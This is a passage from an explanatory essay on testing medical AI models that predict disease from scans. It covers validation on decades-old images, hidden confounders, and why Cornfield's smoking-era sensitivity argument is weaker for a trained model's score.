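Nobody could tell which features the retinal networks had used, but researchers could check the networks' answers against medical records. Fragment length is easy to understand, and a larger study can test it. The hardest connections are neither easy to understand nor easy to test. For example, a model might find a pattern in the brain scans of 40-year-olds and link it to dementia at 75. If radiologists could not describe the pattern, they could not explain the link, and no experimenter could test it by giving the pattern to some people and not to others.

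Researchers could test the prediction by waiting 35 years, but old scans can shorten the wait. They could train the model on scans from some hospitals and apply it to decades-old scans from others, where the patients' later diagnoses are already known. This is the same approach as training on old abstracts. It would show whether the score predicts dementia in new groups of people, although the old scans would come from older machines and patients who lived in different conditions.

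Finding out why the score predicts dementia is much harder. Researchers normally rule out confounders by listing them and comparing people who match on each one, such as people of the same age and sex whose scans came from the same machine. But if researchers don't know what the model responds to, they can't be sure the list is complete. In the knee study, a network prevented from using one clue learned another.

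Researchers can calculate how strong an unknown confounder would have to be to fully explain the connection between a model's score and a disease, even if they don't understand the score. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used the same argument in the debate over smoking and lung cancer. If people with a high score develop dementia at three times the rate of everyone else, a hidden common cause could explain the whole difference only if it were at least three times as common among high scorers as among everyone else.

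However, the argument is weaker for a trained model than it was for smoking. Training selects whatever best predicts the outcome, so it would find a strong confounder, whereas people did not take up smoking because it predicted cancer. The calculation can therefore rule out weak confounders without making strong ones unlikely.

A hospital could still use such a score to decide whom to examine more often, as long as it keeps checking the predictions on its own patients. But if a treatment lowered the score, that would be no reason to think the treatment also prevents dementia.
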